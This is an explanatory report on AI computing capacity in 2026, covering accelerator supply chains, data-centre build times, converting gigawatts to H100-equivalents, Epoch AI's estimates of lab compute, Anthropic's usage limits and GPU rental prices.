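# AI computing capacity in 2026: chip shortages, gigawatt contracts and forecasts of future need

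## How AI computing is made, housed and rented

AI compute is the computing capacity that companies use to train and run AI models. Nearly all of it comes from accelerators, which are processors built to do the huge number of parallel calculations a neural network requires. Accelerators must be installed in servers, in a building with enough electricity and cooling for them.

In 2026 frontier labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which develop the most capable AI models, wanted more computing capacity than chipmakers and data center builders could deliver. The labs and the cloud companies that serve them reserved capacity years ahead, in contracts that state the amount in gigawatts, a measure of how much computing a site can power. Whether that capacity arrives on time, and whether it proves too little or too much, depends first on how chips are made and put to work.

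### From wafer to chip

Most companies that design accelerators own no chip factories. Nvidia, the market leader, designs its chips and pays other firms for every stage of manufacture, a strategy it calls "fabless" in its annual report (NVIDIA, 2026). AMD, its main rival in GPUs, does the same. Google and Amazon design their own accelerators with help from specialist chip firms. Broadcom helps Google with the TPU, and Marvell and Alchip help Amazon with Trainium.

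The logic die is the part of the chip that does the calculating. It starts as one patch on a 12-inch silicon wafer. For the leading accelerators, that wafer usually comes from TSMC, a Taiwanese company that manufactures chips to its customers' designs. In 2026 the main accelerator families were moving to N3, TSMC's family of 3-nanometre processes. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks this supply chain, estimates in its *Methodology* that an N3 wafer costs about $20,000 and yields dozens of usable accelerator dies.

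A logic die can process data faster than ordinary memory can supply it, so designers surround it with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacked memory chips. Three companies make it: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. Nvidia's B300 carries 288 gigabytes of HBM, about twice as much as its H200. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) puts memory at about two-thirds of the cost of an accelerator's components by the end of 2025.

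TSMC then joins the logic die and the HBM stacks in a packaging process called CoWoS. It places them side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon wiring with shorter and denser connections than a normal circuit board allows. Packaging cannot begin until both the logic and the memory have arrived, so a shortage of either holds up production. Analysts therefore count logic, memory and packaging capacity separately when they estimate how many accelerators the world can make.

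### From chip to working rack

Contract manufacturers such as Hon Hai (also known as Foxconn) and Wistron assemble the chips into servers and test them. The usual product is now a whole rack, such as Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, which holds 72 GPUs and 36 ordinary processors in a cabinet a little over two metres tall. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, the rack's processors draw more than 100 kilowatts, about as much as 100 American homes and ten times as much as a rack in a conventional data centre. Fans cannot remove that much heat from so small a space, so coolant runs through metal plates mounted on the chips, transfers its heat to a water circuit and returns. Operators therefore can't install these racks in an old server hall without changing its power and cooling systems.

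Accelerators are only part of the cost of an AI system. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* estimates that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon spent roughly $53 billion on chip components in 2025. That figure excludes the network switches, storage, cooling, power equipment, buildings and land that a working system needs.

Data-centre developers find the land and the power. The best-known project is Stargate Abilene in Texas, which Crusoe is building for OpenAI's use and which should draw about 1.2 gigawatts. Epoch AI estimated the cost of construction and computing equipment at $32 billion; Gillett (2026), in *What's really slowing down the AI buildout*, expects well over $40 billion. Other developers offer colocation, in which tenants rent powered, cooled space and install their own machines.

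Developers choose sites mainly for their power. Closeness to users matters little, because a signal from Texas reaches Tokyo in about 50 milliseconds, while a model may take ten seconds to write a thousand-word answer. The connection to the grid matters more. Gillett argues that the United States has enough electricity for its data centres but has difficulty getting it to them. Before a large site can draw power from the grid, the utility has to study the extra load, plan upgrades to its transmission lines, buy equipment, build lines and a substation, and obtain approvals, according to Electrical Contractor's *How long does it take to power a data center*. Some developers start with gas turbines on the site and connect to the grid later, which is the plan at Abilene.

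Once the roof is on, crews fit out the interior, install the racks and network them. Epoch AI, which tracks construction through satellite images and permits, counts a building as operational only when its cooling and power equipment are also in place.

### Who rents to whom

AI labs usually rent computing capacity from a cloud company. The biggest are the hyperscalers (Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Meta and Oracle), which own many data centres and use part of the capacity themselves. Neoclouds such as CoreWeave, Nebius and Nscale are newer and mainly rent out AI chips. They need long commitments from customers because they buy expensive hardware before the rent comes in. The obligations on each side vary considerably between contracts.

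One company can play several roles in the supply chain. Google designs the TPU, runs it in its own data centres, supplies TPU capacity to Anthropic, and owns Google DeepMind, which competes with Anthropic. Amazon also fills data centres with its own Trainium chips, whereas Meta, xAI and Microsoft rely mostly on Nvidia, according to Epoch AI. A lab may therefore seek compute from a competitor, and its choice of provider often determines which chips it gets.

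The lab uses the computing capacity it rents for research, training and inference. Researchers test methods, often at small scale, to find those worth a bigger investment. Training makes a model by adjusting its internal numbers over an immense body of data, and a large run can occupy around 100,000 accelerators at once. Inference runs the finished model to answer a question or carry out a task. The model's output consists of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and "reasoning" models produce many of them before the user sees an answer.

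Much of the same hardware can do all three jobs, so a lab can move capacity from one to another when it runs short. A lab decides when to start a training run and how big to make it, but the amount of inference it runs depends on how much customers use its models. In the letter that opens its annual report, Nvidia writes that inference has overtaken training as the dominant workload. Nvidia gives no figures and sells hardware for both, so the claim is better evidence of the direction of the change than of its size.

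### How long each step takes

Demand for inference can change within weeks. Anthropic added $6 billion of annual recurring revenue in February 2026 alone, largely through its coding tool Claude Code, according to *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026), published by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. Chiam, Xie and Wang think Anthropic would have added more with more compute.

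Nothing on the supply side moves that fast. C.C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, gave the times for fabs (chip factories) on the *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) and the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026) reports Epoch AI's range for data centres.

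| Step | Typical time | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| New chip process, from development to full production | 5 to 7 years | Company statement, July 2026 (TSMC) |
| New fab | 2 to 3 years to build, then 1 to 2 years to ramp up | Company statement, April 2026 (TSMC) |
| Finished logic wafer to shipped accelerator | About 10 weeks | Estimate (Epoch AI) |
| Large data centre, from start of construction to operation | Just over 1 year to about 3.6 years | Estimate, January 2026 (GlobeSt) |
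| Grid connection for a large site | 4 years or more, against 12 to 18 months in 2022 | Trade-press figure (Electrical Contractor) |
| Finished roof to first operation, including rack installation | About 150 days | Working assumption (Epoch AI) |

Some of these figures understate the full wait. The ten weeks start when the wafer is complete, so they exclude its time in the fab. Epoch AI measures data centre construction from when land clearing or building work becomes visible, and by then the developer may have spent a long time securing land, permits and power. The grid figure covers the connection of a single large customer. Where the wider network also needs new infrastructure, the wait can be five to 15 years, according to *Why some data centers wait years for electricity* (Mercer, 2026).

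The steps overlap, so the wait for a project that starts from scratch is closer to the length of the slowest step than to the sum of them all. For example, a cloud company can order chips while the data center is under construction, and a developer can apply for a grid connection before construction starts.

Even so, the slowest step, bringing a new fab to full production, takes far too long to meet an unexpected rise in demand. Suppose that in January 2027 the labs discover they need twice the compute they had planned for, and TSMC starts a new fab that month. On Wei's figures, the building would be ready between early 2029 and early 2030, and the ramp-up would end between early 2030 and early 2032. In April 2026 TSMC listed three new sources of N3 wafers that were under way: a fab in Tainan, due to begin volume production in the first half of 2027, one in Arizona in the second half of 2027,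 and one in Japan in 2028. The Arizona building was already complete when Wei spoke, but volume production there was still more than a year away.

More money doesn't shorten this by much. In July 2026 TSMC raised its capital budget for the year to between $60 billion and $64 billion, from a range of $52 billion to $56 billion. Its chief financial officer, Wendell Huang, linked higher spending to growth in later years. To raise output sooner, TSMC is converting equipment from its 5-nanometre lines to N3, getting more wafers out of existing machines and shifting work between fabs. Chiam and colleagues think these measures fall well short. New tools need cleanroom space, the dust-free floor where chips are made, which has to be built first. In March 2026 the group expected that TSMC would be unable to meet demand in full for two years, during which one customer could get more wafers only if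 another gave some up.

Buildings can sometimes go up much faster than the table suggests. xAI reportedly built its Colossus 1 site in 122 days after being told it would take two years, and Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, updated in November 2026, gives less than two years from empty land to operation for the largest sites. Building faster gets a company its share of chips sooner but doesn't increase the total supply, because the accelerators still come from the same few production lines. The quick projects are also the ones that found power and labour. Martucci (2026), in *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles*, reported in September that shortages of skilled workers and equipment, along with local opposition, were threatening even high-profile projects backed by big technology companies.

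All of this pushes buyers to commit early. When business is growing, Nvidia may secure components by placing non-cancellable orders, paying premiums or putting down deposits, and its customers face similar pressure. The capacity that labs can use in 2027 therefore depends largely on guesses they and their suppliers made in 2025 and 2026.

### What counts as a shortage

Here, a shortage means that buyers want more compute at the current price than sellers can deliver. If a lab would use ten times as much compute were it free, that is not evidence of a shortage, and neither is a forecast that the lab will need ten times as much in 2030.

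In a simple market, a shortage ends when the price rises enough that some buyers drop out, even if no more chips are made. Part of the market for AI compute works this way, because the price of renting a GPU on demand can change at any time. Other parts adjust slowly. Memory makers, for instance, sell HBM under contracts that fix the price for a period. Where the price can't rise quickly, buyers wait in line or the seller decides which buyers to supply.

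All of these signs were visible in 2026. Chiam and colleagues observed in March that on-demand rental prices were rising even for Nvidia's Hopper GPUs, which were almost two generations old. This is striking because old chips would normally rent for less as better ones arrive. They had also asked every neocloud they knew for a small cluster, and none had one available. This second observation is weaker evidence because it comes from one firm in one month, and a customer looking for a small cluster probably gets much lower priority than a lab with a multi-year contract.

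Accounts conflict on how TSMC rations its capacity. Wei told investors in April that although capacity was tight, TSMC does not "play favorites" among its customers. Chiam and colleagues describe TSMC as a kingmaker that was giving AI companies clear priority over makers of consumer electronics. TSMC has a reason to reassure the customers who lose out, while the analysts' account rests on their own model of how wafers are allocated. The disagreement may be mostly about motive. Every N3 line is full, so each accelerator order that TSMC accepts takes wafers that a phone maker could have had, whatever TSMC's reasons.

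## Measuring capacity in gigawatts and H100-equivalents

Gigawatts (GW) are a suitable unit for computing contracts because power limits how many machines a site can run. They don't work well for comparing how much AI two companies can train or run, since some chips do far more calculation per watt than others. For that comparison, analysts convert gigawatts into H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100 GPUs that would have the same total peak speed. The conversion takes a single division, but the result can easily be wrong by a factor of two if the analyst mistakes what the gigawatt figure refers to.

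### What a gigawatt figure refers to

A site's grid connection is the most power the utility has agreed to deliver. The site may draw less than that for years while it fills up, or more if it has its own gas turbines. Whole-facility power is what the site draws with everything running, including cooling, lighting and losses in the transformers. Critical IT load is the part available to the computing equipment: accelerators, ordinary processors, storage and network switches. A simple formula links facility power to IT load:

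facility power = IT load × PUE

Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the total power a site uses divided by the power that reaches its computers. It would be 1 if every watt reached them, and cooling raises it.

A campus that draws 1 GW in total and has a PUE of 1.25 has an IT load of 0.8 GW, and the accelerators get only part of that. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a public dataset, gives power as the sum of the chips' thermal design power, which is roughly the most a chip can draw continuously. An AI data centre typically draws about twice that sum. The campus's owner could therefore correctly report 1 GW, its tenant 0.8 GW, and an analyst who added up the chips about 0.5 GW.

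The stage of the project can matter even more. Contracted capacity may be years from existing, and a site under construction may not have any computers yet. Epoch AI estimates that Stargate Abilene, the 1.2 GW project in Texas, held about 250,000 H100e in December 2025 and 510,000 in May 2026, compared with a projected one million in November 2026. For much of the time that people called it a 1.2 GW site, it had about half of its projected computing capacity or less. Headlines can also obscure a project's stage. *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center* (James, 2026) reported in July that the Chinese developer Z.ai had finished building the site but had switched on only part of it.

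### From watts to H100-equivalents

Epoch AI compares chips by the peak number of dense 8-bit operations they can perform per second. "8-bit" means each number is stored in eight binary digits, a low precision that labs now widely use for both training and inference. "Dense" means the count excludes any speedup from skipping zeros. An H100 can perform about 2 quadrillion of these operations per second. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

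Where only the power is known, the formula is:

H100e = power ÷ watts per H100e

The divisor varies widely between chips. The table uses Epoch AI's January 2026 estimates of rated power and speed, and the last column divides power by speed.

| Chip | Rated power (watts) | Speed (H100e) | Watts per H100e, chip only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 400 | 0.32 | 1,270 |
| Nvidia H100 | 700 | 1.00 | 700 |
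| Nvidia H20 (slowed down for sale in China) | 400 | 0.15 | 2,670 |
| AMD MI300X | 750 | 1.32 | 570 |
| Google TPU v6e | 380 | 0.93 | 410 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 500 | 0.67 | 740 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 700 | 0.77 | 910 |

On these figures, TPU v6e chips provide about six and a half times as much peak computing per watt as H20s.

For a whole site, the divisor should be roughly double the chip-only figure in the table, because the servers, network and cooling also use power. Amazon's New Carlisle campus in Indiana, which Anthropic uses, fits this rule. Epoch AI put it at about 700,000 H100e on about 1.1 GW, or 1,570 watts per H100e. Its chips are largely Trainium2, and doubling the chip-only figure for Trainium2 gives 1,480 watts.

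### OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts

OpenAI is the only frontier lab that has disclosed its capacity in gigawatts over several years. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives a conversion for each year.

| End of | Power (disclosed by OpenAI) | Computing capacity (Epoch AI's estimate) | Watts per H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 GW | 103,000 H100e | about 1,900 |
| 2024 | 0.6 GW | 386,000 H100e | about 1,550 |
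| 2025 | 1.9 GW | 1,743,000 H100e | about 1,100 |

OpenAI's computing capacity grew about 17 times in two years, while its electrical power grew about 9.5 times, because newer chips do more computing per watt. By the end of 2025, most of its capacity was in Nvidia's Blackwell generation, whose B200 and B300 chips each count as about 2.5 H100e. A GB200 NVL72 rack has 72 such chips, or about 180 H100e. Its processors draw a little over 100 kilowatts, which is somewhat above 560 watts per H100e, compared with 700 watts for an H100 chip alone.

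The values in the last column of the table are Epoch AI's own assumptions recovered by division, not measurements. Epoch AI assumed a mix of chips for each year, took their power needs from the specifications of Nvidia's chips and servers, and derived the H100e from those. Its 90% confidence interval for the end of 2025 runs from 1.25 million to 2.19 million H100e, which corresponds to about 1,520 down to 870 watts per H100e. The 2023 figure is even less certain, because "0.2 GW" could be rounded from anything between 0.15 and 0.25 GW.

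The 1.9 GW input is also uncertain. OpenAI's chart labels its last bar "2025E", which usually indicates an estimate. Epoch AI interprets the figure as the total electrical capacity of the data centres OpenAI rents. If it covered only the IT load, the same 1.9 GW would support about a quarter more chips, assuming a PUE of 1.25.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) also checks OpenAI's estimated capacity against its spending. Media reports put the company's 2025 cloud computing spending at $16 billion, and dividing that by plausible rental prices gives a broadly similar capacity. If the fleet grew at a constant percentage rate from 386,000 to 1.74 million H100e, it averaged about 900,000 over the year, and $16 billion works out at about $2 per H100e per hour.

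The 1.74 million figure probably leaves out the computing that Microsoft uses to sell access to OpenAI's models through its own cloud. Including it might add about 25%, and at most 50%. Whether to include it depends on what the total is for, because OpenAI shares in the revenue from those machines but can't reassign them to training.

### The largest single sites

Computing capacity has also grown faster than power at the biggest data centres. Epoch AI found in September 2026 that the record for IT power at one site had doubled every 10 months since mid-2024, while the record for computing capacity had doubled every seven months since August 2024. Power therefore grew 2.3 times a year and computing 3.3 times, which implies that the record site gets roughly 40% more calculation from each watt every year. OpenAI's whole fleet improved more slowly, by about a third a year, as one would expect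 because it still includes older chips.

The record for the largest site rises in jumps, as new buildings open. Google's Papillion site held it in August 2024 with about 80,000 H100e, and xAI's Colossus 1 passed it within a month. New Carlisle then took the lead three times between June 2025 and March 2026. Meta's Prometheus reached 760,000 H100e in May 2026, and Epoch AI projected that Colossus 2 in Tennessee, built by xAI (now part of SpaceX), would reach 1.1 million in July. In November, Colossus 2 was the world's largest. The seven-month doubling time therefore describes the past two years fairly well, but it rests on few data points. When Epoch AI published it in June, it had observed nine records in 21 months.

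### Equal power, unequal computing

Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is probably one of the largest AI data centres in China. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, estimated its capacity largely from satellite images, starting with the cooling equipment. Nearly all the electricity a computer uses becomes heat, so the type, size and number of cooling units on a building indicate how much power the machines inside can draw. The campus has three zones of almost identical three-storey buildings. Cottier and Bye excluded the north zone because its buildings have far too few cooling towers for modern AI servers. The four finished buildings in the other two zones could support an IT load of 286 megawatts.

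Cottier and Bye then looked for signs that the buildings were running. One image showed what looked like water vapour above a cooling tower. In another, several fans had coloured ghosts around them, a sign that the blades were turning. Three of the four buildings showed signs of operation. *Huawei Horinger*, the site's entry in Epoch AI's data-centre database, also scales each building down to about 76% of capacity, the reported share of racks in use in the surrounding district. That leaves 170 megawatts in operation, so treating the 286 megawatts as current use would overstate it by two-thirds.

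To estimate the number of chips from the power, Cottier and Bye assumed that Huawei installs chips four months after selling them, and looked up what it was selling when each building opened. They estimated about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B, or 81,000 H100e together. The 90% confidence interval is wide, from 36,000 to 141,000. The 910C count would be about 11% of all the 910Cs Huawei had sold by the end of March 2026, which is plausible for a flagship site.

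Horinger thus needs about 2,100 watts of IT load per H100e. At OpenAI's implied ratio for the end of 2025, 170 megawatts would run about 156,000 H100e, nearly twice as many. The true gap is wider if OpenAI's gigawatts include cooling, as Epoch AI assumes, because Horinger's 170 megawatts exclude it.

Colossus 2 has about 14 times Horinger's computing capacity, and Horinger's less efficient chips explain only part of the gap. If Colossus 2 also needs around 1,100 watts per H100e, it draws about 1.2 GW, roughly seven times as much as Horinger. The difference in power then accounts for a factor of seven and the difference in chip efficiency for a factor of two.

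National totals in gigawatts mislead in the same way. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) puts the capacity of data centres of every kind at 56 GW in the United States and over 24 GW in China by the end of 2026, which gives China more than 40% of the American total. But Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that 72% of the AI computing capacity sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10%, or about a seventh as much, in China, including the chips China makes itself. Published estimates of China's data-centre capacity in gigawatts also differ by a factor of 15.

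### How Epoch AI counts sites and chips

One of Epoch AI's two main datasets on the world's AI hardware, the data-centre database, tracks individual sites using satellite images, permits and company disclosures. It began with 13 large American sites, which held about 2.5 million H100e, or some 15% of the world stock in late 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. By September 2026 it covered 86 sites and an estimated 44% of global AI compute. Its dates are approximate because new images and filings arrive only occasionally. Each milestone is dated to the earliest point when Epoch AI expects the site to have reached that level of power, so the actual date may be later.

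More than half the world's AI compute is at sites the database does not cover. Epoch AI relies on its dataset of chip sales for the world total.

Chip designers rarely publish how many units they sell, so Epoch AI estimates sales from revenue. Nvidia reports its revenue from AI computing products every quarter, and the total for February to October 2025 was $111 billion. Epoch AI uses executives' comments on earnings calls to split this revenue between chip models, then divides each part by an estimated average price, such as $33,000 to $42,000 per GPU for the GB200 version of Blackwell. It uses the same method for AMD.

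Shipment figures from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, allow a rare check on Epoch AI's model. Huang said that through October 2025 Nvidia had shipped 4 million GPUs of the Hopper generation (the H100 and H200) and 6 million Blackwells, excluding China. He counted the two dies in each Blackwell package separately, so the Blackwell figure is equivalent to 3 million GPUs. The model had estimated 4.3 million Hoppers and 2.54 million Blackwells. Its Blackwell estimate is about 15% too low, but its high Hopper estimate partly offsets that. With each Blackwell counted as 2.5 H100e, the model would be short by about 850,000 H100e overall, or some 5% of the AI computing capacity bought worldwide by then.

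There is less evidence for the other designers. Google buys its TPUs through Broadcom, so Epoch AI estimates Google's spending from Broadcom's statements about its AI revenue, and the price per chip from production costs and Broadcom's profit margin. Amazon has disclosed a volume for Trainium2, and its large data centres imply a minimum number of chips, but Epoch AI is least confident in this estimate. For Huawei, it combines outside analysts' figures. For Cambricon, a smaller Chinese designer, it starts from the company's annual report. In most of the 90% confidence intervals, the upper end is about twice the lower end.

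The dataset covers the largest chip designers and omits some small ones. Epoch AI counts a chip once the designer has delivered it, whether or not anyone has installed it, and never subtracts retired chips. Including retired chips inflates the total less than it might seem, because sales have grown so fast that the last two years of shipments make up most of the stock, and few chips that new have been scrapped.

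### The world stock and its growth

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the industry had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. An earlier figure of 15 million, from January, is still cited. The two don't conflict, because the January release used Nvidia accounts that ran only to October 2025, and Epoch AI puts sales through the end of September 2025 at about 16 million.

At the end of 2025, fewer chips were running than had been sold. About 16 million H100e were in operation if deployment lags sales by one quarter, or about 12 million if it lags by two. The neocloud CoreWeave said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and by late 2025 it took weeks, which supports the higher estimate. But Nvidia may book a sale when a server maker receives the chip, well before the cloud company does, so 12 to 16 million is a reasonable range. The five best-resourced frontier labs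 together probably used less than half of that capacity.

The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported that the 15 million H100e in the January release needed over 10 GW. That is about 670 watts each, which is consistent with the rated power of the chips alone. The data centres housing them would need roughly 20 GW, in line with the "tens of gigawatts" in Epoch AI's July 2026 overview of AI energy use.

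The usual estimate is that total AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022, doubling every seven months. It roughly tripled in 2025. In October 2026, Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* found that a different measure, the capacity sold each quarter, had grown more slowly, at about 2.5 times a year since 2024. In 2023, when the H100 arrived and ChatGPT had just set off the boom, quarterly sales were growing roughly six times a year.

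The stock can grow faster than sales when it starts small, as it did in 2022, because each year's shipments are then much larger than the existing stock. But if annual sales keep growing 2.5 times a year, the stock's growth must eventually settle near the same rate. The old rate of 3.3 describes 2022 to 2025 well but is probably too high for later years. About 13 million of the 20 million H100e were sold in 2025, so extrapolating sales growth of 2.5 times gives roughly 33 million more in 2026.

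It is less clear whether sales growth is still slowing. Epoch AI sees some evidence of it, but the effect is not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between chip generations. Nvidia had recently begun shipping its next-generation Rubin chips, but had recorded no revenue from them by the end of its July quarter. Google's chips are evidence against a slowdown. Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, worth 2 million H100e, according to Josh You's *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*. That is double the computing capacity it shipped the quarter before, and more than OpenAI's fleet had at the end of 2025.

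### What H100e leaves out

An H100e count measures the theoretical peak speed of a set of chips and leaves out other properties, such as memory. Nvidia's H200 has 141 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory compared with the H100's 80, but Epoch AI counts each as one H100e because they calculate equally fast. Buyers don't regard the two as equal, because memory often limits a chip's output during inference more than calculating speed does.

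H100e also leaves out networking and utilisation. A large model runs across many chips that constantly exchange results, so slow links between them waste capacity that H100e counts in full. Utilisation, the share of peak speed that a lab actually gets, depends on the lab's software and on how steadily work arrives. A lab that reaches 40% of peak gets a third more from the same hardware than one that reaches 30%. A small gap in H100e between two labs is therefore weak evidence of which can do more, but the gap between Horinger and Colossus 2 is far too large for these corrections to eliminate.

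These omissions also affect measured growth. In November 2026 Epoch AI published an Inference Performance Index, which rates chips on memory and communication between chips as well as raw speed. Li applied it to the chip-sales data in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* and found that capacity for agentic inference, in which a model works through a task in many steps, grew 4.6 times in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6 times. The exact multiple is less reliable than the direction, because it depends on which models and tasks the index's designers chose to represent. But if it is even roughly right, H100e figures considerably understate how fast the supply of agentic inference has grown. Buyers in 2026 still could not get all the compute they wanted, so their demand for agentic inference had probably grown even faster than the supply.

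## Demand in 2026: users, prices and rationing

In the spring of 2026, companies that wanted to rent GPUs at the going price often couldn't find any, and Anthropic was limiting how much its paying customers could use its models. By late November, rental prices were falling and some sellers had unrented servers. OpenAI and Anthropic probably contributed most to the shortage, although together they used no more than about a fifth of the world's AI compute at the start of the year.

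### What the largest labs used

Epoch AI has estimated how much compute the five best-resourced frontier labs were using at the end of 2025 for research, training and inference combined. The estimates count the chips each lab could use, whoever owned them.

| Lab | Median estimate (H100e) | 90% interval (H100e) | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | Its own power figures |
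| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | Google's chip purchases, and a guess at DeepMind's share |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | OpenAI's estimate of Anthropic's power |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | Meta's chip purchases, and a guess at the lab's share |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million | Company statements about its Colossus sites |

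The estimates for OpenAI and DeepMind overlap so much that either company could have had more computing capacity. Epoch AI first took OpenAI's 1.9 GW to be total power, but by September thought it was much more likely to be IT load, which excludes cooling. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives that reading a weight of 90%. If the 1.9 GW included cooling, OpenAI would have had only a little over 1 million H100 equivalents (H100e), which Epoch AI finds surprisingly low. A separate calculation from OpenAI's cloud spending gives 1.64 million H100e.

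OpenAI told its investors in a memo that Anthropic had about 1.4 GW of power, a number OpenAI had an obvious interest in making small. The figure has some independent support, since Amazon's New Carlisle campus alone held about 470,000 H100e at the end of 2025 and Anthropic also rented many Nvidia and Google chips elsewhere. Spending is harder to reconcile with the memo, because Anthropic's 2025 cloud bill was only 42% of OpenAI's, while its power was about three-quarters of OpenAI's. Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year, or paid less per chip because so many of its chips were Amazon's and Google's own designs.

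The hard part of estimating DeepMind's computing capacity is working out its share of Google's. Epoch AI estimates that Google owned about 5 million H100e, of which 3.4 million were running. Google's chief financial officer has said that about half of its AI compute serves Google Cloud. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind's models and research used 35% of the Cloud half and 57% of the other half, or 46% overall, which gives DeepMind 1.58 million H100e. Epoch AI uses the same method for Meta, assigning 52% of the running chips to Meta Superintelligence Labs and adding a small amount of rented capacity. It calls the Meta split "vibe-sy" and isn't much surer of the Google one.

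### Who used the rest

The medians for these five labs add up to about 6.1 million H100e, or 38% to 51% of the 12 to 16 million in operation. The estimate that the labs used less than half of the world's AI compute follows from these figures.

Some of the remainder went to older and less conspicuous kinds of AI. Meta runs large neural networks to choose the posts and advertisements its users see, and Google does similar work for advertising, search, maps and translation. These internal uses took roughly 1.6 million H100e at the two companies, based on Epoch AI's median estimates. Roughly 4 to 8 million H100e remain. Epoch AI gives no breakdown of these but lists likely users, including smaller developers of language models, companies running open-weight models (which anyone can download), and people building models for images, video, biology and robotics. Cloud companies also sell access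 to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, which may account for another 5% of the world total.

Ownership of AI compute is far more concentrated than its use. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic owned almost none of the compute they used. To get more, they had to outbid other customers or persuade an owner to build it.

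### Research and inference

In 2025 OpenAI used roughly half its compute for research and development (R&D), which includes training, and half for inference. R&D's share was larger in 2024. OpenAI's reported cloud spending rose 2.4-fold between the two years, so its inference spending must have risen by more than that. R&D still cost about $8 billion in 2025. In 2024, most of OpenAI's R&D compute went to experiments and other research rather than final training runs.

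Anthropic also spent most of its 2025 compute budget on research and training. In Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*, Lennart Heim, who used to lead compute research at the think tank RAND, cited reports that put the share at around 60%.

A lab's R&D budget depends less on current customers than on what managers and investors expect future models to be worth. The lab could therefore keep wanting more compute for a while after its customers had stopped spending more. It could also cut back sharply while its customer numbers were still growing, if investors lost confidence.

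### Coding agents and Anthropic's revenue

Coding agents drove much of the growth in demand in early 2026. By spring, four million developers a week were using OpenAI's coding tool Codex. An agent reads a body of code, writes changes, runs tests and tries again when they fail, so a single request can use far more tokens than a question to a chatbot. Heim calculates that if ten times as many people use AI ten times as heavily, the provider needs close to 100 times as much compute.

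Anthropic's revenue gives a better idea of the scale of demand. Its annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter and was reportedly approaching $45 billion by May. The October prospectus for Anthropic's stock-market listing supports these figures. It gives second-quarter revenue of $11.6 billion, or about $46 billion a year, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026).

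Revenue comparisons with OpenAI need care because the two companies have counted sales through cloud companies differently. When a cloud company sells access to Anthropic's models, Anthropic counts the whole price as revenue and the cloud company's cut as an expense. Before 2026, OpenAI counted only its own 20% share of such sales. OpenAI has claimed that its accounting rules would have reduced Anthropic's $30 billion in annualised revenue by about $8 billion. Even after that deduction, Anthropic's annualised revenue would have more than doubled in three months.

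Anthropic's compute grew much more slowly. The company spent around $3 billion on compute in the first quarter and $5.6 billion in the second. To serve all the new customers, it had to earn more revenue per chip, and limiting heavy users was one way to do that.

### Usage limits

In late March some of Claude's heaviest users were reaching their five-hour usage limits in 20 minutes. Anthropic told subscribers that their allowances would run down faster at peak hours. It also stopped some outside tools, including the agent OpenClaw, from using flat-rate subscriptions. A few weeks earlier it had lowered a default setting for how its models think. Customers also experienced outages, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars*.

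OpenAI had more capacity and used it to compete. When Anthropic capped peak-hour use, OpenAI said it would double its own limits. But OpenAI was also choosing which products to run, and began closing its video generator Sora while Codex was growing.

Anthropic's shortage resulted partly from caution. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said there was "no hedge on earth" against buying too much compute, and signalled that he would rather lose some customers for a time. Anthropic also schedules training around peak hours, which frees chips for customers when most of them are awake.

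Usage limits alone are weak evidence of a shortage. Subscribers on a flat monthly plan pay nothing extra for each request, so they will ask for more than the provider can afford to supply. Heim notes that a subscriber who uses AI ten times as heavily costs the provider about ten times as much. Anthropic would therefore have needed some kind of limit even with plenty of chips. But the limits tightened suddenly, especially at peak hours, which does suggest a shortage. Heim's impression was that the labs preferred limits to higher prices because everyone could then still use the product.

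### What it cost to rent a GPU

The rental market is a cleaner test, because customers pay for every hour. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that the price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose 38%, from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Even after prices rose, the market met the definition of a shortage, because on-demand capacity, which customers rent without a long commitment, had sold out for every type of GPU. Customers who had some wouldn't give it up.

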